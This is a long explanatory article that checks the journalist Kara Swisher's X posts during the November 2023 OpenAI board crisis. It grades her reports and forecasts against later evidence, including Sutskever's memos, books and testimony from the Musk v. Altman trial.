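# Kara Swisher's posts on X during the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

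## The firing, the reporter and the later evidence

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him were leaving the board. The directors had said publicly that Altman was "not consistently candid" with them but gave almost no detail, which left reporters to supply it. Kara Swisher, a technology journalist with decades of contacts in Silicon Valley, was among the most active. She posted what her sources told her on X (formerly Twitter), along with predictions and her own judgements of the people involved. Other outlets repeated her posts, which helped shape the public's first impression of who had turned on Altman and why. A law firm, two biographers and a magazine have since investigated the same events, and a federal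 trial has also covered them, so much of what she wrote can now be checked.

### The board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise the money that large AI models require, and capped what investors could earn. The nonprofit's board controlled both. Its directors were therefore responsible for the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and did not owe investors any particular return. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board.

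The board had six members. Three were insiders: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a policy research centre at Georgetown University. None of these three held equity in the company, according to OpenAI's (2023) statement announcing the firing.

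OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Early in 2023 the board had nine members, so a majority took five votes. Three members left during the year and nobody replaced them, which lowered the majority to four, the number of votes that Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley had between them.

OpenAI's staff also had money at stake. The company was preparing a tender offer, a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the firing put that sale in doubt.

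### 17 to 22 November

Times are Pacific.

- Friday 17 November: Altman joined a video meeting at noon and the board fired him at once, by Brockman's account. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also took the chairmanship from Brockman but asked him to stay on as president. He quit within hours.
- Saturday 18 November: Investors began pressing for Altman's return. A briefing on their efforts, on the page of The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*, has a time stamp of 3:47 pm, a little over a day after the firing.
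- Sunday 19 November: Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. Shortly before midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there.
- Monday 20 November: The employee letter appeared, in which OpenAI staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it and said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing.
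- Tuesday 21 November: At least 725 of about 770 employees had now signed, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). Late in the evening OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo.
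- Wednesday 22 November: Much of the world woke to the news, which is why many accounts give this as the date of his return while OpenAI dates its decision to the 21st.

Fortune (2023) reported that Altman officially resumed the post a week later, on 29 November, and that he confirmed Sutskever would not be on the board.

### Swisher and Altman

Swisher became known for covering the internet at *The Wall Street Journal*. She built a business with Walt Mossberg, the *Journal*'s technology columnist, and founded the All Things Digital conference and the news site Recode. She later wrote for *The New York Times*. By the time of the firing, she had stopped daily reporting and hosted two podcasts, *On with Kara Swisher* and, with Scott Galloway, *Pivot*. Fortune (2024) called her "a sometimes confidant of tech executives" in a piece on her memoir, *Burn Book*.

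Altman is one of the executives Swisher knows well. They met when he was about twenty and running Loopt, his first company. In *Burn Book* she writes that since 2005 she has "come to know and like the young entrepreneur." Disconnect's *Kara Swisher's story about Sam Altman is falling apart*, a hostile essay from the spring of 2024, quotes that sentence against her and accuses her of passing on the version of events that Altman wanted told.

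Swisher explained her posts to Altman himself when he interviewed her on stage in San Francisco in March 2024; the transcript is in City Arts & Lectures' *Kara Swisher in the hot seat!* (2024). She told him that "pretty much everybody" had been calling her during the crisis. False rumours about his private life were going round, some of them anti-gay in her view, and it bothered her that people who should have known better were repeating them. Recode was gone and she had no daily outlet, so she posted each "little scooplet" on X and on Threads, Meta's rival network. She also admitted that she enjoyed it.

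Swisher refused to name her sources but told Altman that he was not among them. He had promised to call her back and, as she remembered it, had not. Altman thought he had called once things settled. If either is right, he did not brief her himself while he was out of the job, though people close to him may well have. In one of her first posts, she quoted somebody "on the Sam side" and somebody else who thought the firing was right. She also said on stage that someone in the opposing camp had warned her humanity was doomed unless she helped to stop Altman.

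So Swisher had sources on both sides and had said she liked Altman. Her liking for him is a reason to check, in each post, whose account she was relaying and where she had begun to argue a case, though it does not make any particular report false.

### How the posts spread, and what survives

Her posts were a few sentences long, mostly cited unnamed "sources," and spread quickly. Techmeme, an aggregator that technology reporters watch closely, picked them up. On the day of the firing, *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) in *Fortune* quoted her on the departures she expected and on a "misalignment" between the profit and nonprofit camps. The next day, Gruber (2023) reproduced several of her posts in his technology blog, Daring Fireball, and wrote that she had been "all over the story." Ars Technica based part of its account on her sources, and Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened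 At OpenAI?* then presented her posts alongside the Ars Technica account.

Someone reading the coverage that Saturday could easily have counted four or five outlets making the same claims. Some of those claims came only from Swisher, who had perhaps one or two sources for them. Other outlets repeating her claims does not confirm them; that takes evidence from someone who did not get it from her.

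No complete public archive of Swisher's posts exists. Their wording survives mostly where others copied it that week, in news stories, on blogs and in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), a running compilation of the coverage. A few also survive on Threads, including one that a reader linked to while discussing the employee letter in *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023). The surviving posts are a skewed sample because people copied what seemed important or startling at the time. Dull posts that proved right and minor ones that proved wrong were less likely to survive, so the available posts can't be used to calculate an error rate for everything she wrote.

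The time of a post is easier to recover, because X builds each post's ID number from the time of creation, the number of the server that generated it and a sequence number. Dividing the ID by 4,194,304 (2 to the power 22) removes the server and sequence numbers and leaves a count of milliseconds from a fixed moment in November 2010. For the Swisher post numbered 1725678898388553901, the count is about 411.4 billion, which puts it at about 4:54 pm Pacific on 17 November, not quite five hours after the firing. A news story's time stamp is a poor guide to when she posted something. The *Fortune* story is stamped 12:40 pm Pacific but mentions Brockman's resignation, which came hours later, so *Fortune* evidently kept adding to the story under its first stamp.

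### The later evidence

The first formal inquiry was the WilmerHale review. OpenAI (2023) disclosed that December that Taylor and Summers, the two newcomers on the three-member board, had chosen the law firm. According to OpenAI, the firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. That makes the review strong evidence on one question, the directors' reasons. But the client was the company that had just taken Altman back. OpenAI released a summary in March 2024 but not the report itself, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), so nobody outside can see which witness supported which finding.

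Two books followed in 2025. Keach Hagey, who had covered the crisis for *The Wall Street Journal*, wrote *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the extract on the firing, describes it as based on insider accounts. Such accounts are useful for establishing the order of events inside the boardroom, such as who took which complaint to whom, but they are limited to what insiders choose to tell a biographer.

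Karen Hao, also formerly of the *Journal*, wrote *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI that can show how far back the quarrels of November 2023 went. Hao told The Information that Altman has given different people contradictory versions of the same stories. That is a reason to be cautious about any account that comes from him alone, including those in her book.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*, drawing on internal documents and, according to The Trichordist's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, more than 100 interviews. Its most useful material here is the set of memos, about 70 pages long, that Sutskever compiled for his fellow directors before the firing. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reported that some directors took them as proof against Altman. Because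 the memos predate the crisis, hindsight cannot have influenced them. But Sutskever was building a case, and the memos are better evidence of what the directors had read than of whether each allegation was true.

The last source is *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company and its leaders of abandoning its founding purpose. It reached a jury in California in spring 2026. Sutskever testified in person on 11 May (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Jurors heard a recording of Murati (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026) and watched parts of a video deposition by McCauley, who seemed nervous and at times halting, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). They also heard from Toner. Lawyers produced private messages from the days of the firing,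 including one in which Murati told Altman "this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

Witnesses under oath can be punished for lying, unlike people talking to a biographer, and messages written at the time do not depend on memory. But the witnesses were recalling events from two and a half years earlier, and the lawyers questioning them wanted particular answers. The jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict settles nothing about the firing.

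These sources overlap. Sutskever, for example, wrote the memos and is a witness at the trial, so agreement between his memos and his testimony is still one person's account. Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people who wanted different outcomes.

### Three kinds of post, four verdicts

Swisher's posts fall into three kinds. In a sourced report, she states a fact and attributes it to sources or a document. In a forecast, she says what she expects to happen, often marking it with "my bet" or "my take." In an opinion, she judges the people involved, whether on X or on air.

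A single post can combine sourced reporting with opinion. On the first night, Swisher reported that the directors who voted against Altman found him "manipulative and headstrong," then remarked that this sounded to her like a typical Silicon Valley chief executive. The directors' later testimony can support or undercut her report of what they thought of Altman.

A sourced report contains two claims, that somebody told Swisher something and that it was true. Only the second can be tested while her sources remain unnamed, so the verdicts apply to that one. A report is confirmed if later evidence independent of her supports its substance, and contradicted if better evidence goes against it. It is partly confirmed if one part is supported and another is contradicted or lacks support. It is untested if nothing published since bears on it, however plausible it sounds. Forecasts get the same four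 verdicts, based on what then happened. Opinions get none, since no document can prove a board incompetent, but the facts she based them on can be checked.

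## The first night: departures and Sutskever's role

Late on Friday afternoon, about five hours after the firing, Swisher posted that more senior people would leave OpenAI that night. By seven she had named Sutskever as the man behind Altman's removal. She also bet that Altman would have a new company by Monday.

### The order of the posts

*A torrid love affair with GPT-5 has not been ruled out* (Rhaomi, 2023), a discussion on the community site MetaFilter, is the best guide to when people saw Swisher's posts. Readers there copied posts and news stories as they found them, and each comment shows its Pacific time. A copied post may have appeared earlier than the comment, but not later. The ID numbers of two of the evening's posts, one by Swisher and one by Greg Brockman, give their times to the minute.

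The same discussion shows what her rivals were reporting, including The Information and Alex Heath, an editor at the technology site The Verge. Bloomberg's *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out* (Giles, 2023), timestamped 8:22 pm Eastern (5:22 pm Pacific), also reported Brockman's exit.

| Pacific time | What became public | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|
| Probably just before 4:54 pm | Swisher: "a lot more major departures" are coming tonight | First in a reader's copy of her posts |
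| 4:54 pm | Swisher: the profit and nonprofit sides were at odds; one source calls the firing a "coup," another calls it right | Post ID |
| By 4:58 pm | Brockman has left | MetaFilter |
| 5:22 pm | Bloomberg's story on Brockman | Story's stamp |
| By 6:56 pm | Swisher: Sutskever was behind the firing | MetaFilter |
| By 7:06 pm | Swisher: Microsoft and other partners learned of it minutes before the announcement | MetaFilter |
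| By 7:39 pm | The Information: staff had argued over AI safety, and some asked Sutskever about a "coup" | MetaFilter |
| By 8:22 pm | Heath: Sutskever was "instrumental" | MetaFilter |
| 8:42 pm | Brockman's account of the firing | Post ID |
| By 6:10 am Saturday | The Information: three senior researchers have resigned | MetaFilter |

Later accounts support Swisher's report that Microsoft had very little notice. By 7:50 pm, a MetaFilter reader was complaining about her "repeated digs" at the board's inexperience. Her bet about a new company is missing from the copy of her posts that another reader made at 7:06 pm, so she may have posted it after that. Slashdot carried it on Saturday.

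### The departures

Swisher labelled the news of coming departures a scoop and did not describe her source. Brockman had probably already left, so her post should not count as a prediction of his resignation. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* quotes Amir Efrati and Jon Victor of The Information, who wrote that by Friday afternoon he had decided to resign. The MetaFilter discussion also listed his exit among the known facts at its start. Swisher's word "more" suggests that she meant departures beyond those that had already happened.

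Swisher almost certainly reported the next three resignations before The Information did. Jakub Pachocki was OpenAI's director of research, Aleksander Madry ran a team that evaluated risks from AI, and Szymon Sidor had been a researcher there for seven years. All three told associates on Friday that they had resigned. Swisher's post was public by 7:06 pm and had probably gone up two hours earlier. A MetaFilter reader who described The Information's new articles at 7:39 pm did not mention any resignations, and linked to its story about them only the next morning.

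Swisher's report was confirmed in substance. Three people are fewer than "a lot" implies, though two of them ran important parts of the company's research. Ars Technica, in the account that Slashdot reproduced, described the three as loyal to Altman. Anyone who knew of their plans that afternoon was probably close to them, so Swisher's information may have come from someone close to Altman's side of the dispute.

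In the same post, Swisher assumed Altman would make a statement that night. He did, jointly with Brockman, who posted it at 8:42 pm.

### Naming Sutskever

Swisher reported that Sutskever "was at the center of this." She wrote that his tension with Altman and Brockman over "role and influence" had grown, and that "he got the board on his side."

She probably posted this between 5:19 and 6:56 pm. At 5:19, a MetaFilter reader was still inferring from the list of directors that Sutskever must have voted against Altman, and cited Swisher only on the nonprofit's goals. At 6:56, another reader wrote that she had "now" posted about Sutskever. The Information's articles were up by 7:39 pm, and some may have been up for nearly an hour by then, so she may have beaten it by minutes or not at all.

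*The Information* had a transcript of that afternoon's staff meeting, which is better evidence than an unnamed source. At least two employees asked Sutskever whether the firing was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover," and he replied that the board had been doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* reported a similar defence, citing a person briefed on the remarks. Swisher's claim went further than either report, since Sutskever could have defended the firing without having started it. Heath wrote that he had heard the same thing as Swisher and credited her by name, but he may have been talking to the same people.

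Other reporters were still guessing at different causes. Fortune (2023) cited the newsletter writer Eric Newcomer, who said people wanted to know how much money OpenAI was burning. It also cited Reed Albergotti of Semafor, who reported that Altman had been raising a separate venture fund but could not say whether it mattered.

Brockman's post was the first account from someone directly involved. He wrote that Sutskever had texted Altman the night before to arrange the noon call, and had given Altman the news on the board's behalf. Sutskever then texted Brockman at 12:19 pm and sent him a video link four minutes later. Until Sutskever testified, only unnamed sources had addressed whether he led the board.

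### How the four votes came together

In a deposition in *Musk v. Altman* on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because it had not been feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The investor Reid Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left the board in 2023, which created such a majority.

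Hagey had described this wait in her reporting, and Sutskever confirmed it when a lawyer read him the sentence. But she had also written that he expected employees to cheer the firing, and he said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. At the trial in May 2026, he said he had spent a year gathering proof against Altman.

Sutskever said the memos grew out of conversations with Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley about complaints over Altman's management. He said they were concerned, and that one or all of them then asked him for screenshots to support what he was saying. He thought D'Angelo most likely made the request.

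Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo on Altman, which opened by accusing him of lying and setting his executives against one another. He wrote a separate memo on Brockman; *The New Yorker*'s figure of about 70 pages may cover both. He sent the Altman memo only to the three outside directors, using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." Sutskever wanted Altman fired, and by Thursday evening the directors had decided to fire him.

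Sutskever did not speak to several of the people whose experiences he described in the memo, including Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. He recommended that the directors talk to some of the colleagues he named, but did not know whether they had. In the deposition he called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He also said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge."

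### Whether he won the board over

The outside directors had complaints that did not come from the memo. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board about the release of ChatGPT, which came out a year before the firing, and about his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. According to later reporting, McCauley had been trying to talk to executives without Altman present, while Altman wanted to know about any contact between directors and employees. There is less evidence about D'Angelo. If he did ask for the screenshots, he was taking the complaints seriously by then, but Sutskever may have persuaded him to.

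Sutskever and Toner were not long-standing allies either. He testified that they had not spoken often in 2023 before their conversation about Altman. In October of that year, she published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, and he thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed her possible removal with Altman and supported it at least at one point. Within weeks, he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

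In August 2024, Fortune (2024) was still citing Swisher for a split between Altman and Brockman on one side and Sutskever and Toner on the other. That describes the vote well enough, but the camps were not settled, as Sutskever had been willing to see Toner go only weeks earlier.

There is still a good case for Swisher's wording. The outside directors had been unhappy for months but had not acted, and they needed a fourth vote to do so. Sutskever helped turn their doubts into a decision by bringing that vote, documents from inside the company, and a clear view that Altman should go.

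"Role and influence" is also partly right. Bloomberg reported that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023 and that Sutskever then appealed to other directors. Sutskever also testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. But if Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, losing responsibility that October cannot have first prompted him to consider it. His written case was based on complaints about Altman's honesty and management, which Swisher did not mention in this post. An ally of Altman would have had reason to describe the dispute as a struggle over position, and Sutskever had reason to describe it as a matter of principle.

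Swisher's report that Sutskever was at the centre of the crisis is confirmed, chiefly by his own sworn testimony. Her claim that he got the board on his side over a struggle for influence is only partly true.

### What the posts missed: Murati

Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, the chief technology officer, as did much of the information in the accompanying text. When asked why he had not checked her information with others, he said he "fully believed" it. He thought he had probably shown her the finished memo.

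Murati's testimony supports the general picture. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her answers from the recording that jurors heard. Asked whether she had found Altman candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she replied "not always." She agreed that he had undermined her and set other executives against one another. Sutskever is therefore unlikely to have distorted her complaints, but her testimony does not independently corroborate them, because she was their source. Hao's *Empire of AI* also reports that both Murati and Sutskever took concerns about Altman to the outside directors that autumn.

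None of Swisher's surviving posts from the first night mentions Murati, which is understandable. The directors told Murati of their decision on Thursday night, according to Brockman, and the public knew her only as the executive they had chosen to take over. By Sunday she was among the executives pressing the board to reinstate Altman and Brockman, as Fortune (2023) reported. Few people outside the board could have known what she had given it, and those on Altman's side may not have known either. *The Washington Post* reported in December 2023 that complaints from senior employees had been a major factor in the firing, and *The New York Times* named Murati the following March.

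Swisher's posts that night described a conflict between Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, but did not mention that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also had complaints about Altman. This omission made the firing look more like Sutskever's campaign than it was.

### "A new company up by Monday"

Swisher wrote that Altman had pushed "too far, too fast" at OpenAI's recent developer conference. She labeled this "my bet" and named no source.

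Altman and Brockman considered a start-up that weekend. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* quotes two industry analysts, Dylan Patel and Daniel Nishball, who wrote that starting from nothing would probably have set the pair back more than a year. The possibility was useful to Altman in the meantime. On Saturday evening he posted that he loved the OpenAI team, and employees reposted him with heart emojis. *Why OpenAI employees were posting all those heart emojis* reports that several sources told Heath the hearts were meant to show the board who would follow Altman to a new company.

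But Altman was also negotiating to get his old job back. Kwon told staff on Saturday night that OpenAI was "optimistic" about his return, according to Fortune. When those talks failed, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and Greg Brockman, and Nadella announced the move late on Sunday, according to Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*. On Monday, Nadella acknowledged on CNBC that neither man had officially signed on as an employee.

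Swisher was right that Altman would not stay idle for long. By Monday he had a new venture of sorts, a research team inside Microsoft, which he had not yet formally joined. But that team was not a new company, so her forecast of one was wrong.

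## The return talks and the employee letter

While Altman was deciding between a start-up and his old job, Swisher also posted about the terms on which he might return. She said little about the talks over the weekend and much more from Monday 20 November, when she published the employee letter.

### The weekend

Over the weekend of 18 and 19 November, Swisher wrote that Altman would return only if Microsoft and "some other big names" got seats on OpenAI's board. Skift, a travel news site, covered this because Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, is a close friend of Altman's and looked like a candidate. Skift said she had "reported" it, but she appears to have offered it as an assumption about what would happen.

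Other reporters had a similar picture. Fortune's running timeline had Bret Taylor joining a new board along with someone from Microsoft. In Bloomberg's *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse*, Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) also expected Taylor to join, but some of their sources did not know whether Microsoft would take a seat. Microsoft did not get a seat, but according to Fortune it received a non-voting observer, who can attend board meetings. Taylor and Larry Summers are big names, so Swisher's forecast was partly confirmed.

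The talks centered on whether the directors would resign. According to Fortune, The Verge reported on Saturday that they had agreed in principle to resign and restore Altman. By early Sunday afternoon, Pacific time, Chang and colleagues were reporting that the directors were vetting possible successors but still refused to resign officially. Altman wanted them out as a condition of his return, and Murati, Kwon and Lightcap, the executives running the company in his absence, were also pressing them to leave.

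Swisher's surviving posts contain nothing about this impasse, any deadline for the board, or Emmett Shear's appointment on Sunday night. Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) credited The Information with reporting the appointment first. Other reporters therefore seem to have been ahead of her on the weekend's biggest news.

### Who had the letter first

Early on Monday, Swisher posted a copy of the employee letter with the words "Breaking: 505 of 700 employees @OpenAI tell the board to resign." The signatories said the directors were not competent to oversee OpenAI, had negotiated in bad faith and had never given written evidence for their allegations. They demanded the directors' resignation, the reinstatement of Altman and Brockman, and two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd."

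Wired had the letter at about the same time. The first version of its story, *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns*, reported 490 signatures. Engadget's *Sam Altman will not be returning to OpenAI* (2023) described the count as "originally" over 490, citing Wired, and "now 505," citing Swisher. Staff were adding names all morning, so Wired's figure is very likely the older one. Wired was therefore probably first, though Swisher could have received a later copy of the letter and still posted sooner. VentureBeat wrote that the news broke before 6 am but did not say who broke it.

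Swisher has a better claim to have made the employee letter itself public. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, named her as the person who posted it. A copy of Wired's early story quotes passages from the letter, but only the later version includes the full text.

### From 505 to 747

The number of signatures rose by almost half on Monday. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) added Bloomberg's figure of more than 700 before noon Pacific time. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a *Financial Times* story published in The Irish Times, gave the last count of the day.

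| Monday 20 November, Pacific time | Signatures | Where the figure appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Early morning | 490 | Wired's first version |
| By 7:45 am | 505 | Swisher's post |
| During her interview with Nadella | Nearly 600 | Swisher's question to him |
| By 11:33 am | More than 700 | Engadget, citing Bloomberg |
| 2:10 pm | 738 | Wired's updated version |
| End of the day | 747 | The Irish Times |

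Swisher wrote that OpenAI had 700 employees, but it had about 770. Her figures put support for the letter at 72 percent of staff (505 out of 700), when it was 66 percent. She has not explained the mistake in any surviving post, but it most likely came from a rounded headcount. Axios' *Who is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim CEO after Altman's ouster* (2023) put the company's size at "700-plus" that day. Hetzner and Ivanova also used 700, and VentureBeat used 770 in one paragraph and 700 in the next. By Tuesday Swisher had the right total and was writing about "the 770 committed employees," although by the *Financial Times*'s count 23 of them had not signed.

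The post is partly confirmed. The letter was real, and 505 signatures is consistent with the counts reported before and after it, but Swisher got the total number of employees wrong. The error had little effect, because about 96 percent of the staff had signed by early afternoon.

### How the signatures were gathered

After the board told employees that Altman was not coming back, some stayed up until morning arguing over what to do, according to Wired's updated story. The letter came out of that night's discussions. Dozens of employees posted the same sentence on X: "OpenAI is nothing without its people."

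The senior executives' names came at the top, and VentureBeat counted twelve of them, including Sutskever's. Murati signed first, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article on Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. She had supplied much of the material the directors used against Altman, but three days after they fired him she demanded his return.

Murati has since said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco that June. Toner testified that she thought Murati was waiting to see which side would win and did not realise that her own choice would decide it. Neither explanation implies that Murati had changed her mind about Altman's conduct, since she could have thought him a bad manager and still preferred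 him to the collapse of the company.

Sutskever's reversal was more abrupt. He posted his regret shortly before the letter became public, and by signing it he demanded his own resignation, though he did not say he would leave the board. People familiar with the situation told the *Financial Times*, whose story The Irish Times carried, that staff had been putting increasing pressure on him all weekend. Four directors remained and a majority took three votes, so once Sutskever changed sides, only two of the other three had to give way, as The Verge (2023) pointed out.

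There is less direct evidence of pressure on ordinary employees, but it is easy to see how it would have worked. Anyone who opened the letter on Monday morning found their bosses' names on it. By noon it had 700 signatures, and the people who had not signed stood out. Even outsiders on an online forum looked for missing names, checking the letter for the ten people credited on an OpenAI paper about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. They found two in Swisher's copy, including Sutskever, and five of the nine who still worked at OpenAI when the total reached about 700. Nine people are far too few to show that OpenAI's safety researchers sided with the board, but the count does suggest that support for the letter was less even across the company than the total implied.

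### Money and the offer from Microsoft

Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Most had received equity when OpenAI added its for-profit arm in 2019, according to 中国企业家杂志. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so staff depended on sales like the tender offer to turn them into cash. A buyer had little reason to pay the planned price for a company about to lose its chief executive and most of its researchers. Thrive Capital, the investment firm leading the purchase, was also leading the investors' campaign to reinstate Altman.

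The list of signatures doesn't show that people signed for the money, because an employee who admired Altman and one who only wanted to sell some shares had equal reason to sign. The threat was also an odd one for anyone thinking only of the tender offer, since signing protected the sale only if the directors gave in. If they had refused and everyone had left for Microsoft, the employees' OpenAI shares would have lost most of their value.

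The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of positions for everybody. Sources told Business Insider that these assurances were only verbal and could change, so the staff apparently had no contracts. But Nadella, the one person who could make good on the offer, backed it in public. When Swisher asked him whether OpenAI employees had been promised jobs, he said "That's correct," and told her that anyone who wanted to join could. He would not say what funding the new group would get.

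Leaving OpenAI was a practical option for many employees even if Microsoft's plans failed. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the salaries of OpenAI researchers, and Mustafa Suleyman was recruiting for his start-up, Inflection.

The number of signatures could show the directors that almost nobody in the company would defend them openly, a serious problem whatever the signatories' motives, but not how many people would resign. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and, two sentences later, that they "will take this step imminently", which left room for doubt. The directors were ready to find out how many would leave, according to The Irish Times, but Altman came back first. VentureBeat wrote that the twelve executives had said they would resign, which was firmer than the text. Swisher stayed closer to it, reporting that employees had told the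 board to resign and, in that post at least, making no prediction about how many would leave.

### The Nadella interview

On the same Monday, Swisher released a half-hour podcast interview with Nadella. In her X post announcing it, which Slashdot quoted, she said he felt that he should have been informed earlier, as OpenAI's partner, and that this would change. The edited transcript from On With Kara Swisher (2023) supports her summary. Nadella said that a partner deserves "to be consulted on big decisions" and that Microsoft would never let itself be surprised like this again.

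She then asked whether that meant a board seat or only an observer, and Nadella put off answering. He was no clearer in a Bloomberg interview that day, and Jones (2023) reported in *Fortune* that he had left open whether Microsoft would push for its own directors.

Swisher also told Nadella that Murati had been working to bring Altman and Brockman back even as she took over as interim chief executive. That was accurate, and Bloomberg had reported much the same on Sunday. Nadella's description of his own role is harder to reconcile with other reporting. He told Swisher that he had not really engaged with OpenAI's board over the weekend and that D'Angelo was the only director he knew, but some of the people who spoke to Chang and colleagues said he led the talks between the factions. Both accounts can be true if he dealt mainly with executives and investors. He did mention some conversations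 with the directors, and said they raised no allegations against Altman in them.

The interview also showed how weak the board's position had become. Nadella said that Microsoft had the people, the computing power and the intellectual property rights to carry on if OpenAI "disappeared tomorrow," so the directors could not count on him to defend OpenAI to protect Microsoft's products.

Swisher told Nadella that she did not expect the board to stay, and called this her opinion. Her forecast proved correct the next evening, when three of the four directors who had fired Altman were set to leave.

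### The search for directors

The talks resumed on Tuesday, and Altman's allies were looking for people to fill a new board. Albergotti (2023) reported in Semafor's *Wide search for new OpenAI directors underway as part of talks* that Chesky and other executives were advising Altman, and that the group had contacted a long list of candidates, including Taylor, Hurd and the entrepreneur Eric Ries. Albergotti credited Swisher with first reporting some of the details but did not specify which.

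Swisher posted her main thread of the day at 1:08 pm Pacific (9:08 pm UTC), less than three hours before the last update to Albergotti's story. The thread names Chesky and Taylor but does not describe a search. Semafor may have been referring to a different post that nobody copied.

### The thread of 21 November

Swisher opened the thread by reporting, citing "many sources," that the two sides were having "fruitful negotiations." She then forecast the result, labeling most of that part "my take." OpenAI announced its agreement with Altman late the same evening, so her claims could soon be checked.

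| What Swisher posted | Kind | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The talks are "fruitful" | Sourced report | The sides reached an agreement that evening | Confirmed |
| Chesky and Taylor are helping Altman's side | Sourced report | Albergotti also had Chesky advising Altman, but listed Taylor as a possible director | Partly confirmed |
| D'Angelo and Shear represent the board | Sourced report | D'Angelo kept his seat; Shear was at odds with the directors | Partly confirmed |
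| Sutskever is recused from the talks | Stated as fact, no source given | He had signed the letter, but his role that day is unclear | Untested |
| Altman returns as chief executive | Forecast | He did | Confirmed |
| The new board is larger | Forecast | Three members at first, seven from March 2024 | Partly confirmed |
| Perhaps one current director stays | Forecast | D'Angelo stayed | Confirmed |
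| The others depart with indemnities | Forecast | They departed; the terms are not known | Partly confirmed |
| Microsoft gets seats, "maybe two" | Forecast | One observer without a vote | Contradicted |
| OpenAI remains a nonprofit with a profit arm | Forecast | The agreement left that structure in place | Confirmed |

She also expected clearer rules on communication between the chief executive and the board, and stronger safety rules. The announcement of Altman's return addressed neither. OpenAI adopted new governance guidelines in March 2024, which partly met the first expectation.

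The phrase "the board side" oversimplifies Shear's position. He threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a summary of the crisis on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI. The surviving copy of the thread ends with a similar point, that half of the board's side had turned against it. That line drew far fewer likes than the rest and may be a reader's reply, so it can't be safely attributed to Swisher. When Altman returned, Shear wrote that he was "deeply pleased by this result."

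Swisher's forecast of a larger board proved right only later. Tuesday's deal brought Altman back under a board of three, down from six before the firing and four after it. Part of that board's job was to choose more directors, and in March 2024 it added Altman and three others.

The departing directors could plausibly have asked for indemnity, meaning that OpenAI would pay their legal costs, and perhaps any damages, if somebody sued them over the firing. Investors were exploring legal action by Monday, and one person at a venture fund told the *Financial Times* that it "could come as soon as tomorrow." Swisher may well have heard that the directors were asking for protection. Outsiders can't tell whether they got it without knowing the terms of their departure.

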